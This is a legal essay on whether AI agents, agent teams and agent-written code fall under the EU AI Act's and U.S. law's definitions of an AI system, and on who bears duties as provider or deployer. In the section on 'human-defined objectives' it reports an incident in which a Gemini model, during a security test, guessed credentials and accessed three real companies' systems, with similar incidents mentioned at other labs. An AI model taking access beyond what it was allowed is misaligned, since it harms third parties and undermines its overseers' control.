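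## Whether AI agents and later designs fit the definition

A company that wants to argue that its product is not an AI system has to find a word in the definition that the product fails to satisfy. AI agents look like good candidates, because Congress and the OECD chose much of the current wording before agents were common. In fact agents fit most of it quite well, and some much simpler programs are harder to classify. Five cases show where the difficulties lie:

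1. *Wage regression.* An analyst picks a formula, hourly wage = *a* + *b* × years of experience + *c* for supervisors, and software finds the numbers that best fit past pay records. If it finds *a* = 14, *b* = 0.60 and *c* = 5, the formula predicts €25 an hour for a supervisor with ten years' experience.
2. *Rules engine.* A programmer writes by hand the rules that a hospital's software uses to assign shifts, such as a limit of four nights in a row.
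3. *Agent with subgoals.* A manager tells an agent built on a language model to cut overtime by a tenth. The agent breaks this into steps that nobody specified, then reads rotas, emails staff and changes bookings.
4. *Team of agents.* The manager's agent hands parts of the task to agents from two other vendors.
5. *Agent-written code.* The manager asks an agent for a shift scheduler. The agent writes 300 lines of ordinary code, tests them and stops. The code then runs every night without any AI model.

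### The elements that exclude little

The definition in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act is a convenient starting point because the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (C(2025) 5053, 2025) explain it phrase by phrase. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The guidelines divide the definition into seven elements, six of which exclude very little.

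"Machine-based" includes quantum computers and even biological systems if they can compute, so on this reading the EU did not need California's extra words "engineered or". Autonomy requires only "some reasonable degree of independence". A program can meet this requirement even if a person types in every input, as long as nobody specifies the output by hand, so the wage formula meets it as easily as the agent does. Adaptiveness is optional because the article says a system "may" exhibit it.

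Margaret Mitchell asked what an implicit objective is. The guidelines also define this term, as a goal that nobody has stated but that can be deduced from the system's behaviour, and that may arise from training data or from interaction with the environment. An agent's subgoals fit this description well. The regression has an explicit objective, to minimise the gaps between predicted and actual wages. The last two elements, outputs and influence on an environment, are also easy to meet. A pay forecast that shapes a job offer meets both, as does a rota that staff have to follow.

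In the table, contestable results are in bold. The last four rows apply the 2020 U.S. definition, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), where its wording differs.

| Element | Wage regression | Rules engine | Agent with subgoals | Team of agents | Agent-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptiveness (optional) | No | No | Often | Often | No |
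| Explicit or implicit objectives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infers how to generate outputs | **Contestable** | **Contestable if it searches**, otherwise no | Yes | Yes | **Contestable** |
| Outputs such as predictions or decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can influence an environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *AI system under Article 3(1)?* | **Contestable** | **Contestable if it searches**, otherwise no | Yes | Yes | **Contestable** |
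| US: human-defined objectives | Yes | Yes | **Contestable** | **Contestable** | Yes |
| US: predictions, recommendations or decisions only | Yes | Yes | **Contestable** | **Contestable** | Yes |
| US: uses model inference | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *AI under 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)?* | Probably | **Contestable** | Probably | Probably | **Contestable** |

Each agent in the team meets the Article 3(1) definition by itself, so the team raises no new problem of coverage. Whether the team is one AI system or several is a separate question. For high-risk classification, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a combination as one system when each part's output influences decisions, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

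### What counts as inferring

The remaining part of the definition is "infers", which the European Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition". In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "infers how to generate outputs" as referring mainly to how people build a system. A system meets this condition if its builders used an AI technique, which can be machine learning or a "logic- and knowledge-based" approach, in which a program draws conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded. This interpretation excludes Paul Weitzel's mercury thermometer, because nobody uses an AI technique to build one.

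The guidelines then exclude several kinds of simple software:

- programs that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, including machine learning that replaces one part of a physics-based weather simulation;
- basic data processing, such as database filters and ordinary spreadsheets;
- software only for description, hypothesis testing or charts, such as a sales dashboard;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a hand-written formula;
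- simple prediction rules, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

Some of these programs don't learn from data. Others do, but the Commission excludes them because what they do is so modest. The exclusions therefore go well beyond the meaning of "infers", and a court that interpreted the article independently might not accept all of them.

The wage regression shows how unclear the classification can be. The guidelines mention regression in a single sentence, as an example of "traditional, well established optimisation methods". Read literally, that sentence excludes programs that speed up such methods from the definition but leaves open whether regression itself is excluded. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, also finds that the guidelines conflict with the Act's preamble. According to the guidelines, such programs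 can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, whereas the preamble says that the capacity to infer does go beyond it.

To make the problem manageable, Poretschkin sorts systems by how far the data determine the path from input to output. The table also shows the consequences of two readings of the guidelines.

| Level | What the data determine | Example | If the guidelines exclude regression | If fitting numbers is enough |
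|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Fixed rules | Out | Out |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Linear regression | Probably out | In |
| 2 | The choice among listed formulas | Software picks which variables to keep | Unclear | In |
| 3 | The structure itself | Decision tree | In | In |
| 4 | The features the system works with, too | Neural network | In | In |

The wage formula is at level 1 because the analyst chose experience and supervision as the variables. If the analyst had supplied forty variables and let the software keep the useful ones, the formula would be at level 2. An employer could weaken the case for coverage by having a person choose the variables, even if the finished formula were the same.

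Neither reading is clearly right. The Commission's original proposal for the Act listed statistical methods in an annex, and a later draft from the Council, which represents the member states, named logistic regression as machine learning. The final text leaves out both. This could mean that legislators chose to exclude regression, or only that they chose to stop listing techniques. However, the Act's high-risk list supports the view that regression is covered, because it includes credit scoring, which lenders often do with logistic regression. If regression were outside the definition, the Act would not cover many of the systems that this entry seems to describe.

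How an employer uses the formula also matters. One that runs the regression only to test whether women earn less than men is doing hypothesis testing, which the guidelines exclude. The exclusion no longer applies if the employer uses the same formula to suggest salaries.

The Act's preamble excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This covers a hospital rules engine that goes down a fixed list and gives each shift to the most senior person free. But many schedulers treat the rules as constraints and search for a rota that satisfies them all. The European Commission's guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques, yet exclude a chess program that also works by search. They are also inconsistent about expert systems for medical diagnosis. One passage presents early ones as a prominent example of AI,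 and a later passage refers to certain "non-AI medical device expert systems". The maker of a scheduler that searches can therefore find support in the guidelines for classifying it as AI or for excluding it.

The difference does not matter to workers, who lose the same amount of sleep to a bad rota whichever method produced it. A law on automated decision systems could cover both schedulers. The EU Act is not designed to do so, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) confirm that an automated decision-making system may fall outside it.

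### Code that an agent wrote

The fifth case seems to have the same answer as the fixed rules engine. The scheduler contains no model, does not learn and does the same thing every night. It is an output of an AI system, like a letter drafted by a chatbot, and nobody thinks such a letter is an AI system.

It is unclear whether software that follows fixed rules falls outside the definition when an AI agent wrote those rules. The preamble excludes rules defined "solely" by natural persons, and here the agent defined them. The Commission's guidelines describe basic data processing as following "fixed human-programmed rules", with no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle", but the agent arguably did some reasoning while building the software. The guidelines also allow an element of the definition to be present while a system is being built and absent once it is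 in use.

A program's origin can also reasonably affect how it is classified. Suppose software learns a decision tree from ten years of rotas and prints it as fifty if-then rules. On Poretschkin's scale, these rules are at level 3, which makes them an AI system. The same fifty rules would be at level 0 if a nurse manager had written them.

The tree's rules come from data about the task, whereas the agent worked from an instruction and its general training. A coding agent in this role resembles a developer's tool, and the better view is probably that the finished scheduler falls outside the definition. But the wording doesn't require that view, and the opposite one would cover a great deal of software, because businesses already routinely use coding agents to write, test and deploy it. If an agent's involvement in building a program were enough to bring the program within the definition, a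 regulator would have to work out who wrote each part and whether a person who approved the agent's code without changing it had "defined" the rules.

The American definition avoids the question of authorship, but it leaves unclear whether a system must use model inference. Its first sentence does not mention inference, while its second says that AI systems "use model inference to formulate options for information or action". If that is a requirement, the definition excludes both the rules engine and the agent-written scheduler, because neither contains a model in the machine-learning sense. If it only describes what AI systems typically do, the first sentence is the whole test, and it covers almost any program that makes a decision for a purpose someone gave it.

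### "Human-defined objectives"

The first sentence of that definition, in the U.S. Code (2024), describes AI by what a machine "can" do "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The problem also exists outside the United States. Sun and colleagues found the same phrase in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology, and similar wording in a Chinese national standard.

A recent incident shows why the phrase is difficult. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test. Although people had set the test, nobody had given the model the subgoal of getting into those companies' systems.

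On a narrow reading, a human must set the objective behind each output, so the model was outside the definition when it guessed the passwords. On a wide reading, the chain of subgoals only has to start from a human instruction.

In Custis, Walker and colleagues' *Lineage Entries*, Nathan Walker writes that the phrase does not account for agents that increasingly define their own intentions. Christine Custis gives the example of Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic in which people write general principles and AI models apply them in training other models. Principles are more abstract than objectives, so it is unclear whether people have defined the objectives.

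The OECD's 2023 revision of its AI definition also gives the narrow reading some support. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reports that the revision, which was meant to account for five years of technical advances, removed the phrase "human-defined objectives". Removing it would have been less urgent if it had covered goals that a system sets for itself. But Congress adopted the phrase about three years before the revision, so the revision is weak evidence of what Congress meant.

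The wide reading is better, mainly because the word "can" in the statute refers to what a system is able to do. The overtime agent is plainly able to make decisions for an objective that a manager gave it, and it keeps that ability when it sets a subgoal of its own. The same is true of an agent that works in a team and takes instructions from another vendor's agent, provided that it could also take them from a person. Mitchell's comment on the sandwich example in Custis and colleagues also supports the wide reading, since a person still plays an explicit part in defining the task when the machine works out the steps.

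The narrow reading would also have perverse results under the Senate's layoff-reporting bill, which borrows this definition. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with a closely supervised agent would have to report the layoffs, but if the agent planned its own work, the insurer could argue that no "artificial intelligence" had replaced anyone. A court would need strong textual reasons to accept that a law on AI excludes a machine because it is more independent.

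It remains doubtful whether the definition covers a system that never receives an objective from a person, such as an agent that another agent creates, starts and directs for its own purposes. Walker suggests changing the text to "direct or indirect human-defined objectives". This would settle the ordinary case of subgoals, but "indirect" has no obvious limit. People build or start every machine, so on a broad reading every objective is indirectly human-defined. The phrase would then exclude nothing, and Congress could get the same result by deleting it.

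### Whether an action is a decision

The American definition limits outputs to predictions, recommendations or decisions. The overtime agent also sends emails and changes bookings. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* describes an OECD review of 18 sources that define agents. All 18 mention outputs, which typically take the form of actions. The American list does not include the word "actions".

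This gap is easier to close than the one about objectives. An agent that changes a booking has first chosen that change from the alternatives, and "decision" is a natural word for that choice. The European Commission reads the word this way in its guidelines, where a decision implies a fully automated process that produces an outcome in the system's surroundings. If a person must approve each change first, the output is a recommendation, which becomes a decision if it takes effect automatically, and the definition covers the agent in both cases.

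The guidelines carry no authority in American courts. The American text describes AI systems as formulating "options for information or action", which fits an adviser better than an agent that acts. But an agent has to formulate an option before it can carry one out, so it may still meet the definition.

The older American definition, section 238(g), avoids both problems. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* notes that the definition's fifth formulation names intelligent software agents. Although section 238(g) is the untidiest of the main definitions, it is the clearest on whether agents are covered.

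### The Commission's answer on agents, and its hedges

The European Commission's main statement on the subject is the question-and-answer page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, which says that the definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", although agents are not a separate legal category.

The Commission's reasoning is more tentative than this conclusion. It says an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model, and is an AI system because it will "usually" have some form of interface. It says it can hardly be more precise than "typically" because people use "AI agent" for different kinds of things, and it describes its regulatory considerations as "only preliminary at this stage".

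The argument about interfaces explains how a model becomes part of a system. It doesn't show whether an agent meets the seven elements, and it is little help with an agent that has no general-purpose model. Some products without such a model are called agents. *Lost in Definition*, from the American policy institute CSIS, finds that some industry definitions treat agents as simply rules-based automation behind a user interface. Such a product may well not "infer".

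Others often drop the hedges when they repeat the Commission's statement. The Spanish law firm ECIJA told its readers that the Commission had expressly confirmed that agents are "fully covered" (English version published as *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA*, 2026). This could easily mislead a client with a rules-based product.

The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, shared "preliminary observations" on agents in autumn 2025. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, then asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions, as Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*. On the wording alone, the warning looks too pessimistic, because Article 3(1) has an open list of outputs, the guidelines' account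 of decisions fits actions well, and the definition's last element refers expressly to influence on physical or virtual environments.

The Commission has kept to its view. In September 2026, after the Gemini incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted calls to slow AI development, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The experts Soares interviewed mostly questioned whether the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can act on a model still in testing and not yet on the market. A broader definition of "AI system" would not help the AI Office act at that stage.

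### Covered, but badly described

Scholars appear to disagree about whether all AI agents meet the definition in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act. In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Nannini, Smith and colleagues hold that an agent "satisfies every element" of it. They read "varying levels of autonomy" as covering all agents, from those that need approval for each step to those that need none. They take adaptiveness to cover an agent's memory and its adjustment to feedback, and influence on an environment to cover its use of tools. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more cautious and says that "most" agents can be considered AI systems.

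In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) call the same words about autonomy "a profound mechanical misunderstanding" and argue that autonomy is not a matter of degree. An ordinary chatbot runs its model once and returns an answer. An agent runs in a loop: the model proposes a step, software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model, until the task is finished. A system is an agent only if it has this loop and permission to use tools, however advanced its model is. A small, old model that runs in such a loop and can write to a company's database is therefore an agent in this sense.

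This describes well how agents work, but it doesn't show that any agent falls outside the definition. Osmond and Jego themselves say that an agentic system counts as an AI system under the Act. They object that the definition emphasizes the wrong features, and they have a point. "Levels of autonomy" covers both the overtime agent and the wage formula, so a legislature cannot use Article 3(1) to identify systems that act on their own. A law aimed specifically at agents needs a further term.

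Nannini and colleagues' case is also less complete than "every element" suggests. They say little about objectives, and in a footnote they dismiss a system that changes its own goals without external control as "the domain of science fiction". But the overtime agent only has to invent subgoals to be hard to classify under the American text. The omission doesn't weaken their case under Article 3(1), where implicit objectives count.

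### Designs at the edges

Writing a separate definition of agents also carries risks. Osmond and Jego propose to define an agentic system as one that pursues goals through tools while "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". If that last clause is read as a condition, the law would stop applying to an agent once it broke its instructions, which is when the law would matter most. The clause describes how a well-made agent ought to behave, so it belongs in an operative provision.

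A legal definition that uses the word "agentic" can also exclude some systems. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes "AI agents" as using tools to achieve goals, and "agentic AI" as generally meaning several co-ordinated agents. The OECD offers these descriptions to make discussion clearer. If a legislature used the second one to define a law's scope, a company could avoid the law by giving one agent all the tools it would otherwise have divided among several.

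In the EU definition, "infers" is the easiest requirement to evade. A lender could fit a model to past loans, have an expert replace the fitted weights with nearly identical round numbers, and present the result as a hand-made scorecard. Poretschkin finds that expert involvement during development can significantly affect whether a system infers. Poretschkin also argues that one has to examine the whole workflow, which would reveal that the scorecard came from a fitted model, but only if the lender kept records of that model.

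Excluding "basic data processing" from the definition of AI creates a gap that may widen with time. The European Commission suggests that long and established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing, presumably with methods such as regression in mind. But successful techniques eventually become established, so a bank could one day argue that a neural network it had used for twenty years was also basic data processing, even though the network's effect on borrowers had not changed.

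Other definitions cover too much. In the United States, the Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a summary of a draft bill, describes an agent as a system that can perceive its environment and make decisions with minimal human oversight, and that may act "autonomously or according to preestablished rules or objectives". Because this includes "preestablished rules", the hospital's rules engine could count as an AI agent, even though it is probably not an AI system in the EU. The bill aims to promote competition so that customers have a real choice of agents, and covering a few extra systems may be harmless for that purpose. But if another legislature used this definition in a law requiring agents to be tested before use, a hospital might have to test a program that only applies the hospital's own staffing rules.

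## What the definition leaves unsettled once an agent is covered

Most AI agents meet the usual scope definitions, so the law covers them, but its duties must still attach to something, such as a system that someone can test and a party that must test it. A road toll on "vehicles" raises the same problem. It plainly covers a lorry that pulls two trailers, but the law still has to settle whether that is one vehicle or three, and whether the haulier or the trailers' owner pays. When the European Commission says that the AI Act's definitions are sufficient to cover agents, it answers only the question of coverage.

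In *Regulating AI Agents*, Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt find that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones, and most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems. They also argue that the Act rests on tacit assumptions that fit agents poorly: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the people involved have distinct roles. Other articles of the Act and the Commission's guidance cover these matters, but a legislature that borrows only the definition of "AI system" does not adopt those rules.

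### How many systems a team of agents is

Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another firm's general-purpose model, the AI Act already regulates two things: the model, with duties for its provider, and the agent, with separate duties for whoever provides and uses it. If three agents exchange messages, and two run on one company's language model while the third runs on another's, the Act could therefore count two models and three systems, or two models and one system if the team is a single whole.

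Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, several AI systems count as one for high-risk classification if they form part of a larger AI system and their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". The Commission expressly applies this to agents that work through linked actions.

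The rule is meant to prevent evasion. A vendor could split a program that ranks job applicants into one module that extracts facts from CVs, one that scores them and one that sorts the scores, then claim that some of the modules only perform a narrow procedural task, which the Act exempts. Under the draft, the vendor would lose that exemption because the modules together shape the decision. A "genuinely separable" part that does not feed into the decision can still be exempt. An example is a program that books interviews for people someone else has already chosen.

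This works well when one company designed the combination. When a user connects agents from three vendors, each vendor has stated a purpose only for its own product, not for the team. The draft's reference to joint outputs helps, but for agents the draft also requires that the linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose", and it is unclear whose intention that would be. The team may also change. If one agent brings in a fourth on Tuesday and drops it on Wednesday, it is unclear whether the company had one system all week or two.

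The AI Act's transparency duty requires another way of counting. Since August 2026, providers have had to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The duty does not cover calls between agents whose outputs are not meant to reach a person. The Commission approved the guidelines in July but made them applicable only from formal adoption, once all the translations were ready.

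If two agents in a team talk to people, the team may count as one system for high-risk classification, but each of those two agents has to identify itself. Both ways of counting make sense, because classification is about decisions and the transparency duty is about conversations. A law that borrows the term "AI system" and then imposes a duty, a fee or a fine on "each" system has to specify which count applies.

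### Who the provider is when the user does the assembling

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system "under its authority". The European Commission reads "authority" as responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used, and this responsibility does not require technical control. A company that rents an agent running on a vendor's servers is therefore a deployer even if it cannot see how the agent works. A company is not a deployer if it commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI.

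These roles are easy to assign when one firm sells a finished agent and another uses it. They are harder to assign when a business builds its own agent from one supplier's language model, a second supplier's software for running the model in a loop, and a third's connectors to the business's email and bank account, then adds two pages of instructions.

The Commission gives an example at each end of the range. If a customer fits a finished agent into its existing processes "without the need for modifications or additional components", the seller remains the provider. An organisation that develops a chatbot in-house for its own use, under its own name, is a provider, and also a deployer once it uses the chatbot. The business with three suppliers looks more like that organisation, since none of the suppliers sold it a working agent. An office manager who builds an agent in an afternoon by ticking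 boxes in a commercial product is harder to classify. The manager has added components, but few people would call this developing an AI system.

A party can also take on a provider's duties later. The European Commission lists three routes in Article 25(1): putting one's name on a high-risk system already in circulation, substantially modifying such a system, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third route matters most for agents, because a new instruction may be enough to change an agent's purpose.

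The new provider then needs information that only the old one has. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain that the companies behind general-purpose models usually have more technical expertise, while those further down the chain know more about the setting an agent works in. A model's maker cannot foresee every risk that arises once someone gives the model particular tools. Article 25(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access. The regulation also added breaches of this duty to the Act's list of finable offences.

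*Regulating AI Agents* notes that the original provider owes no such help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one. This large exception is defensible, since a vendor that warned customers against a use should perhaps not have to support those who ignored the warning. It also gives a business a reason to buy a hiring agent whose maker supports that use. But if the business adapts a system despite the warning, the heaviest duties fall on the party that knows least about how the system works.

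The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists another set on substantial modification.

### The intended purpose of an agent that can do almost anything

Most of these roles and duties depend on intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. If that purpose includes none of the uses in Annex III, the system cannot be high-risk under that annex. The provider has to decide this before selling the system, so what customers later do with it does not affect the assessment.

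Classifying a system by the purpose its provider states suits a program that only ranks job applicants, but is awkward for an agent that can also book flights and reconcile accounts. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk rules by describing its agent in harmless terms, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use it. They credit the draft guidelines with bringing "much-needed clarity".

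The draft does settle a good deal. The European Commission would treat a system as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its application or exclude those uses. A disclaimer does not help if the provider's overall presentation in effect promotes what the disclaimer forbids. Imagine three vendors selling identical software:

- Vendor A advertises "an agent for any office task", with no exclusions. Its agent is high-risk.
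- Vendor B excludes every Annex III use in its terms, manual and advertising. Its agent is not high-risk.
- Vendor C has the same terms as B, but its website shows the agent shortlisting job applicants. Its agent is high-risk.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt paraphrase the rule a little more strictly than the draft states it. They say a mere disclaimer fails where the vendor's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable, while under the draft it fails where the vendor provides for or promotes such uses. This matters for capable agents because an accurate manual for one will make many uses look feasible. Vendor B would be safe under the draft's wording but might not be under theirs.

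Identical software can fall into different categories because of what the vendor's website says. Product-safety law often works this way, because a manufacturer can test only for uses it has in mind. The rule also makes vendors say plainly what they are selling. Its weakness is that B loses little by listing exclusions if customers ignore them. The exclusions also appear clear enough to free B from having to help a customer who turns the agent into a high-risk system.

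When a customer uses B's agent for hiring, two provisions could apply. Under the Act, use outside the intended purpose is "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if the provider could have expected it. But Article 25 makes anyone who *modifies* the purpose a provider. If every instruction to use an agent this way counted as a modification, a café owner who asked a general assistant to rank three applicants would have a provider's duties. If none did, a large employer could hire through a general agent and no one would have a provider's duties for that use. The word "modify" does not settle where the line falls, but a workable one probably depends on how lasting and organised the use is.

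Vendor A is no better off. Its agent is high-risk, potentially for every use on a list that runs from biometrics to the courts, so A has to show that it achieves an appropriate level of accuracy. A is the right party to bear this duty, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt object that accuracy presupposes a standard of correctness, which many agents' tasks lack. An agent that allocates limited housing assistance, for example, has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy. No single allocation is correct, so nobody can measure the agent's accuracy.

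Lawmakers can also attach duties based on a system's foreseeable outcomes, so that the provider's stated purpose does not alone decide whether they apply. The 2026 regulation's ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images also applies, under certain conditions, where such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. This approach works for outcomes that people can recognise on sight, but unfair hiring is much harder to recognise from a single output.

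### "Agentic AI" in Annex XIV

In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues wrote that the AI Act did not use "agent" as a legal category. In July, the amending regulation added Annex XIV, which contains the words "Agentic AI". A drafter who wants an official definition of agents might be tempted to cite the annex.

The annex is a list of codes for notified bodies, the independent organisations that check certain high-risk systems before sale. A body has to state in its application which types of system it wants to assess, and the codes set the limits of what it may do. Some refer to products or biometric uses and others to technologies. These are the ones that matter for agents:

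| Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AIH 0205 | Machine learning systems "that learn from their environment", except those under AIH 0401 |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI systems, including those based on general-purpose models |
| AIH 0401 | Systems that use emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI" |

An agent built on a general-purpose language model falls under AIH 0301. That makes it "covered by other codes", so AIH 0401 should not apply, even though AIH 0401 names agentic AI. The phrase "including Agentic AI" could mean only agents that no other code covers, but then AIH 0401 would miss most of the agents now in use. It could also mean that all agents belong under AIH 0401, but that would contradict the words just before it.

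The wording is circular for an agent that learns by trial and error without a language model. AIH 0205 covers the agent unless AIH 0401 does, and AIH 0401 covers it unless another code does. The exception in AIH 0205 suggests that the legislature wanted such agents under AIH 0401. AIH 0301 has no matching exception. A body that wants to assess agents would be safest applying for every code that might cover them.

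That is a tolerable nuisance for a few testing organisations, because the codes determine only who may check a system, not whether the Act covers it, whether it is high-risk or who its provider is. A hiring agent would not normally need a code, because the Act lets providers of recruitment systems assess their own products. The annex also gives no criteria for "Agentic AI", so a law that taxed or restricted "agentic AI within the meaning of Annex XIV" would have no test for deciding which systems it covered. At most, the entry is some evidence that the EU legislature regards agents as AI systems, since every technology code describes a kind of AI system.

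### One agent team under four kinds of law

A hypothetical property company in the EU that repairs flats buys a recruiting agent, a supervising agent and a paying agent from three vendors, connects them and tells them to keep repair times under two days. In one month, the recruiting agent assesses 60 freelance plumbers and gas fitters and contracts 12. The supervising agent assigns 300 jobs, rates the work and ends two contracts. The paying agent makes 12 payments. Each agent is an AI system, so a law that borrowed the AI Act's definition would cover all three. But the operative provisions of such laws need to count different things in different fields.

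| Field | Unit | In this month | If one agent replaced all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | A decision about a person | 60 selections or rejections, 2 terminations, some of the 300 job assignments | No change |
| Tax | A taxable event and a taxpayer | 12 payments to 12 contractors | No change, but a levy per system would fall by two-thirds |
| Liability | A defective product and its manufacturer | One product to identify for each injury | Fewer manufacturers to choose between |
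| Safety | A system | One, containing two or three of the agents | One, with an easier boundary to draw |

*Labour.* The freelancers are not employees, but the draft guidelines interpret the AI Act's employment category as including people who depend on contracts for their living. The European Commission interprets a "decision" there as any act or omission attributable to the employer that materially affects the worker, so the 48 rejections count as much as the 12 contracts. They count even if a manager formally signs them, provided the manager relies significantly on the system's output. Although the Commission wrote this to interpret a safety law, the decision is also the natural unit for labour law, because a worker who complains of unfair treatment is challenging a decision.

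The reasons behind a decision can matter too. In the Commission's view, sending each job to the nearest available plumber would generally not make a system high-risk, but withholding jobs from plumbers who reply slowly could. Permanently locking a freelancer out of the booking app may amount to ending the contract. None of this depends on which agent acted or how many there were.

Ordinary tax law depends on who paid whom. The agents neither pay nor earn, but they can still affect a company's tax obligations. In many countries a company must withhold tax and pay social contributions for contractors who are really employees, and one common sign of employment is working under another's direction. The more closely the supervising agent directs how each job is done, the stronger the case that the plumbers are employees.

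By contrast, the amount owed under a special tax on each "AI system" would depend on how systems were counted. At €1,000 per system, the company would owe €3,000 if the tax office counted each product separately. It would owe €1,000 if the office followed the Commission's rule for combined systems, or if the company bought a single agent to do all the work. Automation would have taken work from the same number of people in each case.

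*Liability.* Suppose the recruiting agent accepts an expired gas certificate, the supervising agent sends the certificate's holder to repair a boiler, and carbon monoxide injures a tenant. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the tenant needs to identify a defective product and its manufacturer, but does not have to work out how many AI systems there were. The product might be the recruiting agent, or the program inside it that read the certificate, since the directive also makes manufacturers of defective components liable. If several parties are liable, the tenant can recover in full from any of them.

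Safety and liability law can also treat the certificate reader very differently. The Commission gives checking professional accreditations against official registries as an example of a narrow procedural task, which is exempt from the high-risk rules. If the property company had bought a program for this task separately, the program could have been outside those rules and still have been the defective product that injured the tenant.

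*Safety.* From December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to employment systems. The recruiting and supervising agents together influence who gets work and who loses it, so under the draft they would count as one high-risk system. The paying agent could stay out if it only transfers a fixed fee for each finished job. If it cuts the fee of anyone with a low rating, it affects a basic term of the work relationship and becomes part of the system. A new pay formula could change which agents the system includes, even if the number and design of the agents stay the same.

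Nannini and colleagues classify each agent separately, by what it does. A recruitment agent is high-risk, while an agent that processes invoices and payments is usually subject to data protection law without being high-risk. They advise providers to make a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Such an inventory would help here, but none of the three vendors could complete one for all three agents, because none knows what the other two agents do. Only the property company could, and it may not regard itself as a provider.

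## Copied wording, frozen references and moving references

A legislature that borrows a definition of AI takes on its unsettled points about agents and their providers. It may also take on changes that somebody else makes to the wording years later. Whether it does depends on how it borrows:

- A *copied definition* repeats the source text's words in the borrowing law, with no legal link between the two. California's AB 316 contains one.
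- A *static reference* is a cross-reference to the source text as it stood on a fixed date.
- A *dynamic reference* is a cross-reference to the source text as amended from time to time.

| Event | Copied definition | Static reference | Dynamic reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers amend the source | Old words stay | Old words stay, but readers must find the superseded text | New words apply |
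| They repeal it | Old words stay | Old words stay | Disputed: the last version in force, or no definition at all |
| They renumber it | No effect | The cited number becomes misleading | The cited number becomes misleading, but a court can look for the text in its new place |
| A court strikes it down | Usually no effect | Usually no effect | Usually no effect until lawmakers repeal or rewrite it |

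As for the last row, a court that strikes down a law normally stops officials from enforcing it but leaves the words in the statute book, so even a dynamic reference still has a text to refer to. If the court objected that the definition itself was too vague, a borrowing law with the same words probably has the same defect, whether it copies them or refers to them.

Many references give neither a date nor the words "as amended". A court then has to decide which kind the legislature meant.

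### The reference canon

American judges start from the *reference canon*, a rule of thumb about what statutory wording normally means. Under this canon, a reference to a general subject, such as the law on income tax, is dynamic, but a reference to a particular statute by title or section number is static. The Supreme Court said in 2019 that a static reference "in effect cuts and pastes" the source as it stood when the legislature made the reference (quoted in Hartnett, *Repairing the Reference Canon*, 2025). The clause "artificial intelligence has the meaning given in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)" cites a specific paragraph, so under the canon its meaning would stay the same after Congress amended that paragraph.

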